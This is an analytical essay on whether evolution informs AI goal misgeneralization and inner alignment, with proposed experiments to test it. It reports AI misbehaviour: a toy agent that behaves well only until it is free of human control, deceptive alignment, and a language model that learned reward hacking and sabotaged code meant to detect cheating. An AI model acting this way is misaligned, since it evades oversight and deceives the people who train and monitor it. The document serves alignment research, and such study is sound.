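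It is also unclear how much language models learn from examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave the examples random labels and accuracy barely fell, which suggests the models used the examples mainly to recognize a familiar task. But Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger models follow reversed labels much more than smaller ones. Kwon and colleagues' models mostly ignored whether the scores of earlier attempts were true, which fits the first finding better.

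Byrnes predicted in 2021 that this kind of training would have trouble producing a strong inner learner. Suppose the outer loop rewards a model for answering questions about a biology textbook. The model can learn from the book while reading it or know the contents beforehand, and the more it already knows, the less it gains from learning. The genome has no room for a textbook, so this competition didn't arise in evolution. Lange and Sprekeler's bandit experiments support the general point, since their networks learned only when learning was beneficial within a lifetime.

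In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a further limit, on how many steps a model can take in a row for each token. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 126 layers with about four successive operations each, so it can take only about 500. It can go further only by writing down intermediate results and reading them again. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, therefore have much more room for search.

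The results from meta-trained networks carry over to language models most directly through the in-context mapping. In those networks, the inner objective mostly matched the outer one during training. But the outer objective of pretraining is to predict text, and a model that pursued it faithfully in context would predict text well, which isn't what its users want but doesn't obviously threaten them.

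### Who supplies the reward

In the experiments with evolved rewards, the programmers gave every agent a reward function that it kept all its life. A language model's reward comes from outside the model, from a grader that scores its answers during training, and the released model usually runs without that grader. *Risks from Learned Optimization* makes the related point that once training ends, a model's output no longer depends on the objective that selected it.

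The evolved rewards show what engineers might choose if they picked rewards purely by results. They show little about what a model pursues after training on a given reward, because the design included a standard algorithm for increasing that reward. Recurrent networks like Duan and colleagues' have no such built-in algorithm, but they receive the reward as an input at every step. A released language model receives only the feedback its users happen to type.

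Pope thinks the source of the reward matters a great deal. In his view, an AI developer could repeat evolution's failure only by meeting three conditions:

1. The developer deliberately creates an inner optimizer whose loss function includes nothing about human values.
2. The inner optimizer receives billions of times more optimization power than the outer one.
3. It runs without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer one.

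Language models do not obviously meet the first condition, since they train on text full of human values and on rewards meant to express them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and can likewise predict what friendly people will say without becoming friendly. The simulations don't settle this, because their agents never learned from records of someone else's values. The closest case is the networks that imitate reinforcement-learning algorithms. They acquired reward-seeking behaviour by imitation, but this doesn't show whether they pursue the reward or only continue the pattern.

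### How directly training corrects behaviour

Evolution could not select against our ancestors' taste for ice cream, because ice cream did not exist. Developers, by contrast, can notice an unwanted behaviour and train against it, as Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Evolution could also change behaviour only through genes, while gradient descent changes the weights that produced the answer. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes breeding as an intermediate case, since a breeder chooses the trait directly.

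Some of the simulations support Pope here. When Luo reversed the reward in the middle of an agent's life, agents whose weights were still learning recovered to nearly the best possible score. Shah and colleagues' agent, whose weights were frozen, kept following a misleading partner despite repeated penalties. Arnold and colleagues' agents had lost the ability to learn from reward, because during evolution they never needed it to change their purpose. Correction can therefore repair a bad goal if it continues and the learner still responds to it.

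Defenders of the analogy reply that training can correct only what shows up in training. Yudkowsky, quoted in Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (2025), argues that the world corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, whereas nothing corrects a goal that fits the reward in every training case but not elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues add the possibility of deceptive alignment, where a capable model with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right one. None of the simulated learners represented its own training process, so they provide no evidence for or against deceptive alignment.

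### How much happens in each loop

Pope bases his second condition on a calculation. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every evolutionary step. Almost all of this learning was lost at death until culture began to preserve it. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

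He uses this to explain the "sharp left turn", Soares's term for a point where an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its apparent alignment does not. Pope argues that humans made such a leap because they found a way to avoid wasting a huge amount of learning, and that AI training has no comparable waste. He cites the meta-learning method MAML, which used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer one, and a follow-up that performed similarly with almost no inner-loop computation.

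The simulations are far below the human figure:

| Learner | Steps in one lifetime |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' agent with an informative arm | 5 |
| Hinton and Nowlan's agents | Up to 1,000 |
| Kanagawa and Doya's prey | About 21,000 per generation |
| Singh and colleagues' agent in Hungry-Thirsty | 75,000 |
| Language model reading one context | Thousands to about a million tokens |
| Human, by Pope's estimate | 1.2 billion |

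A step means something different in each row, so only the rough sizes are comparable. On that basis, the in-context mapping seems closer to the simulations than human evolution is. The simulations also show that a proxy can arise without an extreme imbalance. The agent in Hungry-Thirsty benefited from disliking thirst after 75,000 steps, and in Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, longer lifetimes even favoured a reward closer to the designer's. The imbalance may explain the speed of human progress, but these results don't support Pope's further claim that it explains why human values differ from fitness.

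Long chains of thought come closer to his conditions than anything in use when he wrote. A reasoning model may produce tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem and receive one reward at the end, with no checks on the steps in between. However, each chain starts from weights that contain what the model has already learned, whereas a human baby starts with only what its genes provide. Developers can also read the chain and reward or penalize its contents.

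On the lifetime mapping, the bigger difference is the number of outer steps. Byrnes argued in 2021 that an AGI would need weeks or months, perhaps over a year, to learn about the world from scratch. If a run takes one month and the outer loop's only feedback is which of two runs did better, it gains one bit a month, or 60 bits in five years. That is too little for blind selection to design a learning algorithm, so engineers rely on understanding instead. Even with a 35-bit genome, Chalmers's search ran 40 rules for 1,000 generations.

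Shielding and drift are the simulation results least likely to carry over, because both depend on random changes that build up over many generations, and engineers don't randomly mutate their reward functions. They do run many small experiments, though. Pope quotes OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which describes predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. An outer loop over small runs gets many more steps than one over full-size runs, but it risks the bias that Wu and colleagues demonstrated, where the settings that do best in short runs do badly in long ones.

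Developers also select among finished models. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats each model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief has a true value (its effect on the world) and a test signal (its effect on the model's score in an alignment test). In the simulation, models with higher scores left more copies. When value and signal were uncorrelated, 35% of the final beliefs were deceptive, meaning harmful but good for the score, compared with 25% expected at the start. When value and signal were perfectly correlated, no final beliefs were deceptive. Changing the strength of selection had much less effect.

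In a version with benign, neutral and deceptive clusters, 10% of beliefs were drawn from the deceptive cluster and the final share was 32%. This probably exaggerates the increase, because it also counts harmful beliefs from the neutral cluster. Eicher got significant reductions in deception only by combining better evaluators, tests that adapt, and mutation. His models contain no learner, so the simulation shows how selection by an imperfect test can preserve harmful traits, but not how a model might come to have a goal.

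Pope concludes that if we understand why humans had a sharp left turn, and the cause is absent from AI, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope replies that he is specifically rejecting attempts to treat the human leap as evidence for an AI one, or to rescue evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development. Mowshowitz is right that knowing one mechanism doesn't exclude others, but defenders of the analogy have to name another mechanism and show that AI training shares it. The learner's limits are a good candidate.

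### How limited the learner is

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) gives a reason why evolution had to use crude cues. A brain learns the concept of death from experience, so the concept probably doesn't form in a predictable place. The genome therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. The same holds for many other things people care about, and presumably for genetic fitness.

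Gradient descent adjusts all the weights that contributed to an answer, so it doesn't need to locate a concept in advance. This removes one cause of proxies. But Turner observes that people also have trouble finding a given concept in a trained network, so developers may not be able to check which concept a model's behaviour depends on. If the genome can't detect and reward thoughts about people, Turner also finds it mysterious that people almost always care about others. Human values might then be less discouraging than the analogy suggests, since evolution produced this care by very crude means.

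Yudkowsky and Soares use the size of the genome to argue for pessimism. Natural selection had only about 750 megabytes to work with, much of it repetitive. That was too little to encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, so making people really care about honesty was a simple way to make them look honest. Gradient descent has room for huge numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it is under less pressure to find the simple solution.

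In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment, simulated running animals moved less oddly if they started from a compressed network, which slightly supports this. However, the experiment compared ways of moving, not goals. A small genome can also favour a crude cue over a general rule, so nobody knows whether removing the bottleneck makes proxies more or less likely overall.

It doesn't remove all of them. In Hungry-Thirsty, a proxy did best without any such bottleneck, because it helped a slow learner. Language models learn much better, so they should need less of this help. But when a task is long and the final result comes late, engineers still have the same reason to reward intermediate steps, and a model may come to value those steps for themselves.

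### Leaving the training environment

Pope denies that modern humans are a trained system in a new environment, because each person learns from scratch in the modern world rather than growing up on the savannah and then moving to a city. On this view, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of the same system on different data. A released language model differs because it keeps the weights it learned in training.

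Pope is right about individuals, but the inborn likings encoded in our genome evolved in one environment and now guide learning in another. The equivalent in AI is a company reusing an old reward function to train a new model on new tasks. Human evolution is therefore better evidence about outdated training recipes than about released models.

The simulations include both kinds of change. Zheng and colleagues reused a learned reward to train new agents with reversed controls, which corresponds to Pope's fresh training run. Wang and colleagues moved frozen networks from linked bandit arms to independent ones, which corresponds to releasing a model. Goal failures in trained game agents are also of the second kind. The frozen networks lost performance because they made wrong inferences from rewards, not because they pursued a different goal.

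Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy but draws a less comforting conclusion. In 2025 he replaced evolution with Ev, an imaginary designer who gives early humans their learning algorithm and inborn drives, tests them in Africa, and returns after 100,000 years. She finds ice cream, video games and contraception. Her design worked well in the test environment, but humans then changed their environment.

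Byrnes attributes this to humans' ability to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. He judged that the models available in January 2025 couldn't do this to any significant degree, partly because they didn't retain what they learned in a context. An AI system with this ability would keep creating new options for itself, and developers couldn't test beforehand how it would respond to them. No simulated agent in these experiments invents new options. Kanagawa and Doya's prey change their surroundings by eating the safer food first, which makes the sight of a pitfall a proxy for food, but this is a very small version of what Byrnes describes.

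Beren Millidge and Pope expect alignment to generalize further than capabilities, because people usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a plague can still object to making one, and a model could learn that objection too. Byrnes replies that this helps only if the model's motivation persists as its knowledge and options change.

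For him, much depends on supervision. Ev was away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems and intervene. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* likewise attributes the danger to a lack of close, continuous feedback, whether or not there are generations. Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world supports this view, since revising the agent's reward as its life got longer could have prevented its failure.

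### What reinforcement-trained models seem to pursue

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that analogies are outdated now that we have AI systems to study, and that even poor evidence from those systems should count for more than evolution. It gives the example of estimating war casualties. If most wars have had fewer than a million casualties, that is some guide to the next war, but it is a bad way to estimate casualties in a war for which there are direct reports. One commenter replies that evolution only illustrates a more general argument, which is that we can't tell from a low training loss how a model achieves it, so we can't infer what the model will do in other situations.

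In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a large language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When its instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

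Cheating earned the reward, so it doesn't show that the model's objective differed from the reward. Hubinger and colleagues would call this a problem of outer alignment, a gap between what the programmers intend and what they reward. The spread to other tests is more relevant to the second premise, because the two versions of training rewarded the same cheating but led to different behaviour elsewhere. The reward alone therefore did not determine what the model learned to pursue.

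A model's objective may be unclear even when its behaviour is easy to observe. For example, we might see an agent spend much of an evaluation finding out how the scorer works and still not know what objective it is pursuing.

Knowledge of the scorer helps the agent get a higher score, so the agent may want this knowledge only for that purpose, much as Wang and colleagues' bandit agent first pulled a low-reward arm for the information it gave. Alternatively, training may have made the agent value learning about scorers for its own sake. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to make the knowledge useless and see whether the agent still looked for it.

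In the Anthropic study, reinforcement learning shaped the model's weights directly, and no outer loop selected among learners with rewards of their own. If training is compared to an animal's lifetime, the study covers a single lifetime and no evolution. It is therefore evidence about how reward shapes behaviour, a step that experiments with evolved rewards assume, but not about how an outer objective shapes the reward. It is still better evidence about current language models than any experiment with simulated foragers, because it trained an actual language model on programming tasks.

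### Training that is becoming nested

Pope's observation that nobody trains AI with an outer loop over learners is less true than it was in 2023. Such a loop produced DiscoRL's training rules, although its developers tested them on games and not on frontier language models. DiscoRL also weakens Byrnes's 2021 claim that people had invented every successful learning algorithm. He had allowed for exceptions but knew of none with leading results.

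Language models can also write reward functions, as GPT-4 did for simulated robots in *Eureka* (2023), by Ma, Liang and colleagues. The program trained robots with each candidate, measured how well they did the task, and asked GPT-4 to improve the best functions. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Like Singh and colleagues' method, this searches for an optimal reward, so the reward it finds may also contain proxies that help only this learner in these environments. When a language model grades another model's answers, the reward also comes from a trained network, but the process has a full outer loop only if developers revise the grader according to how the trained models turn out.

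AI companies now also use their models to do part of the research on new ones. Pope named this as one of two ways AI progress could suddenly accelerate, along with AI systems that seek out their own training data. He considers both very different from human evolution and easier to manage, because people can experiment with them as they develop. Byrnes set the evolution analogy aside because engineers understand the learning algorithms they design. But if AI systems propose training methods and people keep the ones that score well without understanding why, the outer loop becomes more like selection and less like engineering.

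## Experiments that could decide between the two sides

An experiment can favour one side only if the two sides expect different results from it. Defenders of the evolution analogy hold that a learner can end up with any goal that fitted its training, whatever outer loop produced the learner. Critics such as Pope and Byrnes blame particular features of human evolution, such as the lack of supervision and the huge amount of learning in each lifetime. Both sides can accept that some trained agent pursues a wrong goal, but they disagree about whether this would still happen if an experimenter removed the features of human evolution that AI training doesn't share.

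The experimenter also needs a measure of the inner objective that doesn't depend on behaviour in training. *Scheming AIs* (2023) illustrates why with a thought experiment in which technology stays frozen while natural selection acts on humans for vastly longer. The winners might value genetic fitness itself, or something close to it such as having many children. Or they might have other long-term goals and pursue fitness to gain power. All three kinds would leave many descendants, so counting descendants could not tell them apart. An experiment therefore also needs a world that changes after selection. It needs control groups that each differ in one respect as well, because the evolution analogy has many confounders, including culture and the fact that selection acts on genomes, which build brains, which then learn values.

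### Keys, chests and mazes

Langosco and colleagues credit Matthew Barnett with proposing a simple test of this kind in 2019. An agent walks through a maze where any key opens any chest, and it earns reward only for opening chests. Chests outnumber keys in training, so an agent that grabs every key does well. The experimenter then reverses the ratio. Barnett also wanted to make the test maze larger to show that the agent was still competent, and to compare the agent with two hand-programmed ones, an ideal key collector and an ideal chest opener. He saw a parallel in people, who still crave calories even though calories are no longer scarce.

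Evan Hubinger proposed several experiments at about the same time. In one, an agent learns to solve mazes with a green arrow at the end, and the experimenter then moves the arrow. In another, the agent observes its reward from the previous step, and the experimenter alters that observation after training. An agent that has internalized its goal should keep pursuing it, while an agent that relies on the observed reward should switch goals.

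Hubinger also saw that such demonstrations can be trivial. If the experimenter makes two goals indistinguishable in training, it is unsurprising that the agent picks the wrong one. He therefore wanted environments natural enough to contain many proxies that the experimenter had not added. He guessed that agents would prefer proxies that are easy to pursue and simple to describe in terms of the agents' sensory inputs.

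Langosco and colleagues trained agents on versions of these ideas, usually for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels. Besides the coin game, they report three experiments:

| Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A red diagonal line and a yellow gem | Goes to the gem in 89% of 102 tries |
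| Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chest |

The agent in the last row sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory display.

Some variety in training made these failures much rarer. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels was enough. Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment and found that agents learned to go for the coin anywhere if it had appeared throughout the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

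Langosco and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". Their agents had no memory and may have followed learned rules without any internal search. The experiments show that an agent can competently pursue a wrong goal without any evolution or inner learning, which helps defenders of the analogy. Critics can answer that a little variety in training prevented the failure in the coin game, so neither side has to give up its position.

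### A toy agent that waits until nobody can stop it

An informal experiment was designed to produce a "treacherous mesa-optimizer", an agent that behaves well only while people control it. The agent starts at the origin of a grid. Its true loss is its squared distance from the diagonal line $y=x$ minus its height $y$, so it should climb while staying near the diagonal. Once it reaches a height of 6, it counts as free from human control. The agent plans ahead using its own learned estimate of the loss. In the published example, it followed the diagonal closely up to that height and then left it.

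The programmer then found a bug. When the agent planned, it could change its estimate of the loss as well as its actions, so it could make a bad plan look good by lowering its standards. After the repair, 20 runs with different random seeds (starting values for the program's random choices) gave these results:

| Behaviour | Runs |
|---|---|
| Obviously misaligned, or never climbed far | 7 |
| Well behaved until free, then not | 2 |
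| Mostly aligned | 6 |
| Almost fully aligned | 5 |

After the repair, the treacherous pattern persisted in 2 of 20 runs, in a weaker form. The programmer had also written the planning step by hand. The toy example shows what such an agent could look like but gives little reason to expect that training would produce one.

### Newer maze experiments

In a 2021 forum post about the first version of their experiments, Koch, Langosco and colleagues wrote that they hoped to start research in more complex and realistic environments. Two later studies still used mazes, but to address more precise questions.

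*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out how rare the levels that distinguish a proxy from the true goal have to be before training misses them. Suppose the two goals call for different behaviour in only a share $\alpha$ of the training levels, and the reward per level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If only 1% of levels distinguish the goals, and training stops anywhere within 1% of the best score, it can produce an agent that follows the proxy.

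The experiments used a keys-and-chests environment and two cheese mazes, and varied $\alpha$, the share of levels that reveal the difference between the wrong goal and the intended one, from 0.001% to 10%. Under ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted until $\alpha$ reached about 10% in two of the environments and about 1% in the third.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is how far the agent's expected reward $V$ falls short of the best possible on that level:

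$$G(\pi,\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\ell)-V(\pi,\ell).$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of its usual place, so the program keeps returning to those levels. In theory, an agent that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret falls short by at most $\varepsilon$ under any mix of the same levels. The most flexible method generalized correctly in all three environments, even at the smallest positive $\alpha$, but only when it used the exact best possible reward. When it estimated the best reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests environment. High scores are hard to reach by luck where chests are rare, so the estimate was probably too low on the levels that mattered most.

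Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about how far training can correct a bad goal. Regret-based training helps when cases that reveal a bad goal are rare, provided the program can find or make such cases and the reward is correct in them.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most agents then had a second stage of training with another object. Afterwards, they tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on (one colour and two shapes in total).

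The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers A to B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. So a proxy that is easy for one network to learn in one environment may not be the easy one elsewhere.

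Values from the first stage also persisted through the second, even when the second goal did not share the feature. When the two goals did share a feature, the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young then built a simple model with a few variables for how much the agent values each feature, and it predicted the agents' preferences well. This is useful for the dispute because a theory that predicts which wrong goal will appear is much easier to refute than one that predicts only that some wrong goal will.

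### Measuring an inner objective

The most direct measure is to print the evolved reward function, if there is one. But the printed values can mislead. In Hungry-Thirsty, for example, being fed and thirsty had a reward of 1.0, but the agents had no way to pursue it. A better approach is to compare how the reward function and fitness rank whole lifetimes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a similar measure that compares a reward function with a person's preferences among samples of behaviour. In a study with 11 users in Hungry-Thirsty, it made them 41% more successful at choosing rewards that trained good agents. An experimenter could replace the person's preferences with fitness. The result would still depend on which lifetimes the experimenter compared, and an agent might not pursue the reward it learned from.

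One way to test the agent itself is to change the value of an outcome, as most of the maze experiments do. If keys become worthless and the agent still collects them, it was not collecting them only for the chests, unless it is acting out of habit or hasn't noticed the change. To rule out these explanations, the experimenter should let the agent experience the new value, then put it somewhere its old movements no longer lead to the keys.

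Researchers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from behaviour, but several goals usually fit the same behaviour, as in the coin game. The agent-and-device test by Langosco and colleagues clearly separated purposeful from aimless paths in a 20-by-20 grid, giving probabilities of 99.99% and 7% that an agent with a goal had produced them. A further weakness is that the researchers had to list the possible goals beforehand, which is feasible for squares on a grid but in few other settings.

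Researchers can also give an evolved reward to a fresh learner, which has none of the old learner's habits. However, the reward can fail because it doesn't suit the new learner, even if the goal it expresses is fine. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty with 5,196 reward functions, varying the learning rate, how much later rewards count, and the learning algorithm. The rankings of the rewards were largely uncorrelated from one setting to another. They also asked 30 experts to design rewards for this world, and 53% produced one that scored some other behaviour above the intended task.

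Researchers can also look inside the network. Langosco and colleagues did this in the coin game, where the agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was high near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place where the critic's estimate was highest. The two parts had learned different proxies, so the agent may have no single inner objective.

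Searches for a learned optimizer in language models often start from a guess about its algorithm. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that training on next-token prediction gives the model a gradient-based optimizer that works on the text in the context. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves this for a certain kind of data, but also that trained transformers generally do not carry out plain gradient descent on that problem. An experimenter who looks only for the expected algorithm could miss a different one.

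### An illustration in Hungry-Thirsty

The design below is an illustration, and the results in its table are calculated. It uses the world of Singh and colleagues, where an agent gains one unit of fitness for each step it is fed and cannot eat while thirsty. The outer loop evolves four reward values: $a$ for hungry and thirsty, $b$ for hungry and not thirsty, $c$ for fed and thirsty, and $d$ for fed and not thirsty. The best values Singh and colleagues found were $a = -0.05$, $b = -0.01$, $c = 1.0$ and $d = 0.5$.

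Now thirst stops blocking eating. Fitness stays the same, so drinking has become useless. New learners start from scratch in the changed world with one of three rewards:

- The evolved reward from the old world.
- The best fitness-based reward from the old world, which has one value for being fed and another for being hungry.
- A reward evolved again in the changed world.

The learners have to be new because an experienced agent would have learned that eating fails when it is thirsty, and might walk to the water because of that outdated belief, whatever its goal. Agents with the fitness-based reward show whether this learner can cope with the changed world at all, and agents with the re-evolved reward show how well it could do. The experimenter records meals, time spent at the water and the length of each route. An agent has a goal failure if it takes short routes but eats much less than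 agents with the fitness-based reward, and a competence failure if it wanders.

It is worth running two versions of the changed world, one with food always available and one where food appears at random in 2% of steps and vanishes unless the agent eats it immediately. Suppose food and water are five steps apart, every move succeeds and the agent finds the best behaviour for its reward:

| Reward | Food always available | Food in 2% of steps |
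|---|---|---|
| Best reward found by Singh and colleagues | Stays at the food, 1 meal per step | Stays at the water, no meals |
| The same, but with $c=-1$ | Goes back and forth, 0.39 meals per step | Stays at the water, no meals |
| Fitness-based (1 if fed, −0.05 if hungry) | Stays at the food, 1 meal per step | Stays at the food, 0.02 meals per step |

With plentiful food, the published reward does no harm, because the agent is always fed and never incurs the penalty for being hungry and thirsty. The result depends on $c$. If $c$ is below about 0.15, the agent earns more of its own reward by leaving to drink whenever it gets thirsty. But selection hardly constrained $c$ in the old world, where thirst returned during only one meal in ten. A meal there was worth $0.9d+0.1c$, which is between 0.35 and 0.55 for any $c$ from −1 to 1, and the best behaviour was the same across that range. Two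 evolutionary runs with equally fit agents could therefore give opposite results in this version.

With rare food, the thirst penalty itself does the damage. If food appears with probability $p$, a thirsty agent that waits beside it earns $(1-p)a+pc$ per step on average. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns $b$. The water is better if

$$b-a>p\,(c-a).$$

For the published reward, the left side (0.04) exceeds the right side (0.021), so the agent never eats. Selection in the old world strongly favoured a penalty of about this size, so most runs should fail this way. The version with plentiful food therefore tests for drift, while the version with rare food tests for a proxy that selection favoured.

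The same design could use a population selected only by survival and reproduction, but the fitness-based control would be harder to define. One candidate is the reward that Abrantes and colleagues give an agent for copies of its genes.

### What each side should expect

Testing evolved agents in a single changed environment would show that an evolved proxy goal can do harm, which critics can accept. An experiment that separates the two sides must vary features that differ between evolution and AI training. The predictions here are inferred from each side's arguments.

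Pope's account of evolution suggests that failures should become more common as lifetimes get longer, because the inner loop then does more learning per outer step. Finding that failures were just as common with lifetimes of 5,000 steps as with 500,000 would count against his account. If proxies only make up for slow learning, failures should become less common with longer lifetimes, since an agent with plenty of time learns to drink without needing a penalty. Defenders would still expect some failures in long lifetimes, because nothing selects against a penalty that has become harmless in the old world. That expectation would be wrong if re-evolved rewards reliably lost the penalty.

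Both sides expect more varied training worlds to help, so an experiment should compare different kinds of variety. One group of agents could train on many more maps, and another could train with 1% or 10% of its worlds changed so that thirst doesn't block eating, the same shares as in the maze experiments. Both groups would then face a change that neither has seen, such as water that lowers fitness. Defenders expect training to fix only the failures it reveals, so it would count against them if more maps alone prevented failures. Critics who expect alignment to generalize well should predict that the second group also copes with the harmful water. If that group did no better than agents trained in the original world, these critics would have to explain why.

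The experiment can be run with either evolution or meta-gradients as the outer loop, keeping the set of possible rewards and the fitness reached in the old world the same. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) reports learning rewards automatically in Hungry-Thirsty over four million steps, so comparing search methods looks practical. Defenders of the analogy need the failure rates to be similar, since their argument relies only on selection by results. A much lower rate with gradients would support the view that gradient descent is a different kind of process. Meta-gradients that cover only the last few updates would make the comparison unfair, because they miss the slow benefits of drinking. Another group of agents should learn its behaviour directly from fitness, with no evolved reward in between, because that is closer to how developers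 train language models.

A final experiment could vary how often the outer loop revises the reward after the world changes: never, once per lifetime or every thousand steps. Pope and Byrnes both emphasize supervision, so they should expect frequent revision to remove most failures. Defenders of the analogy can agree as long as the failures are visible. The two sides would expect different results if the revisions then stopped and the world changed again. If agents that had received a hundred corrections failed as often as agents that had received none, the corrections would have repaired single faults without improving the goal. If they failed much less often, defenders would have to give up the claim that training corrects only the failures it reveals. Early values persisted in Brown and Young's agents, which is a reason to test whether later training overwrites earlier goals instead of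 assuming that it does.

### How many runs it takes

All of these comparisons need more than a handful of runs. Suppose two out of five evolutionary runs end in a goal failure, as they did when Kanagawa and Doya's prey came to like the sight of predators. The observed rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval goes from about 5% to 85%, so five runs are hardly enough to tell whether such failures are rare or normal.

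| Failures | Runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5% to 85% |
| 2 | 20 | 1% to 32% |
| 20 | 50 | 26% to 55% |

The second row matches the treacherous toy after its repair.

The sample size in these experiments is the number of independent runs. A thousand agents from one evolving population are not independent because they share ancestors, and a hundred test episodes with one trained agent reveal little about other agents trained the same way. Brown and Young trained one agent for each of their 108 training histories. Their overall patterns draw on many agents, but a difference between two particular histories could be due to the random seed.

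To compare failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, an experimenter needs roughly

$$n=\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs in each group. For rates of 40% and 20%, that is about 80. Four factors with two settings each make 16 combinations, so 80 runs of every combination would take 1,280. But each run provides information about all four factors at once. Ten runs per combination, or 160 in total, already put 80 on each side of every factor. This is enough to measure the average effect of each factor, though not to find out whether, say, frequent feedback helps only in long lifetimes.
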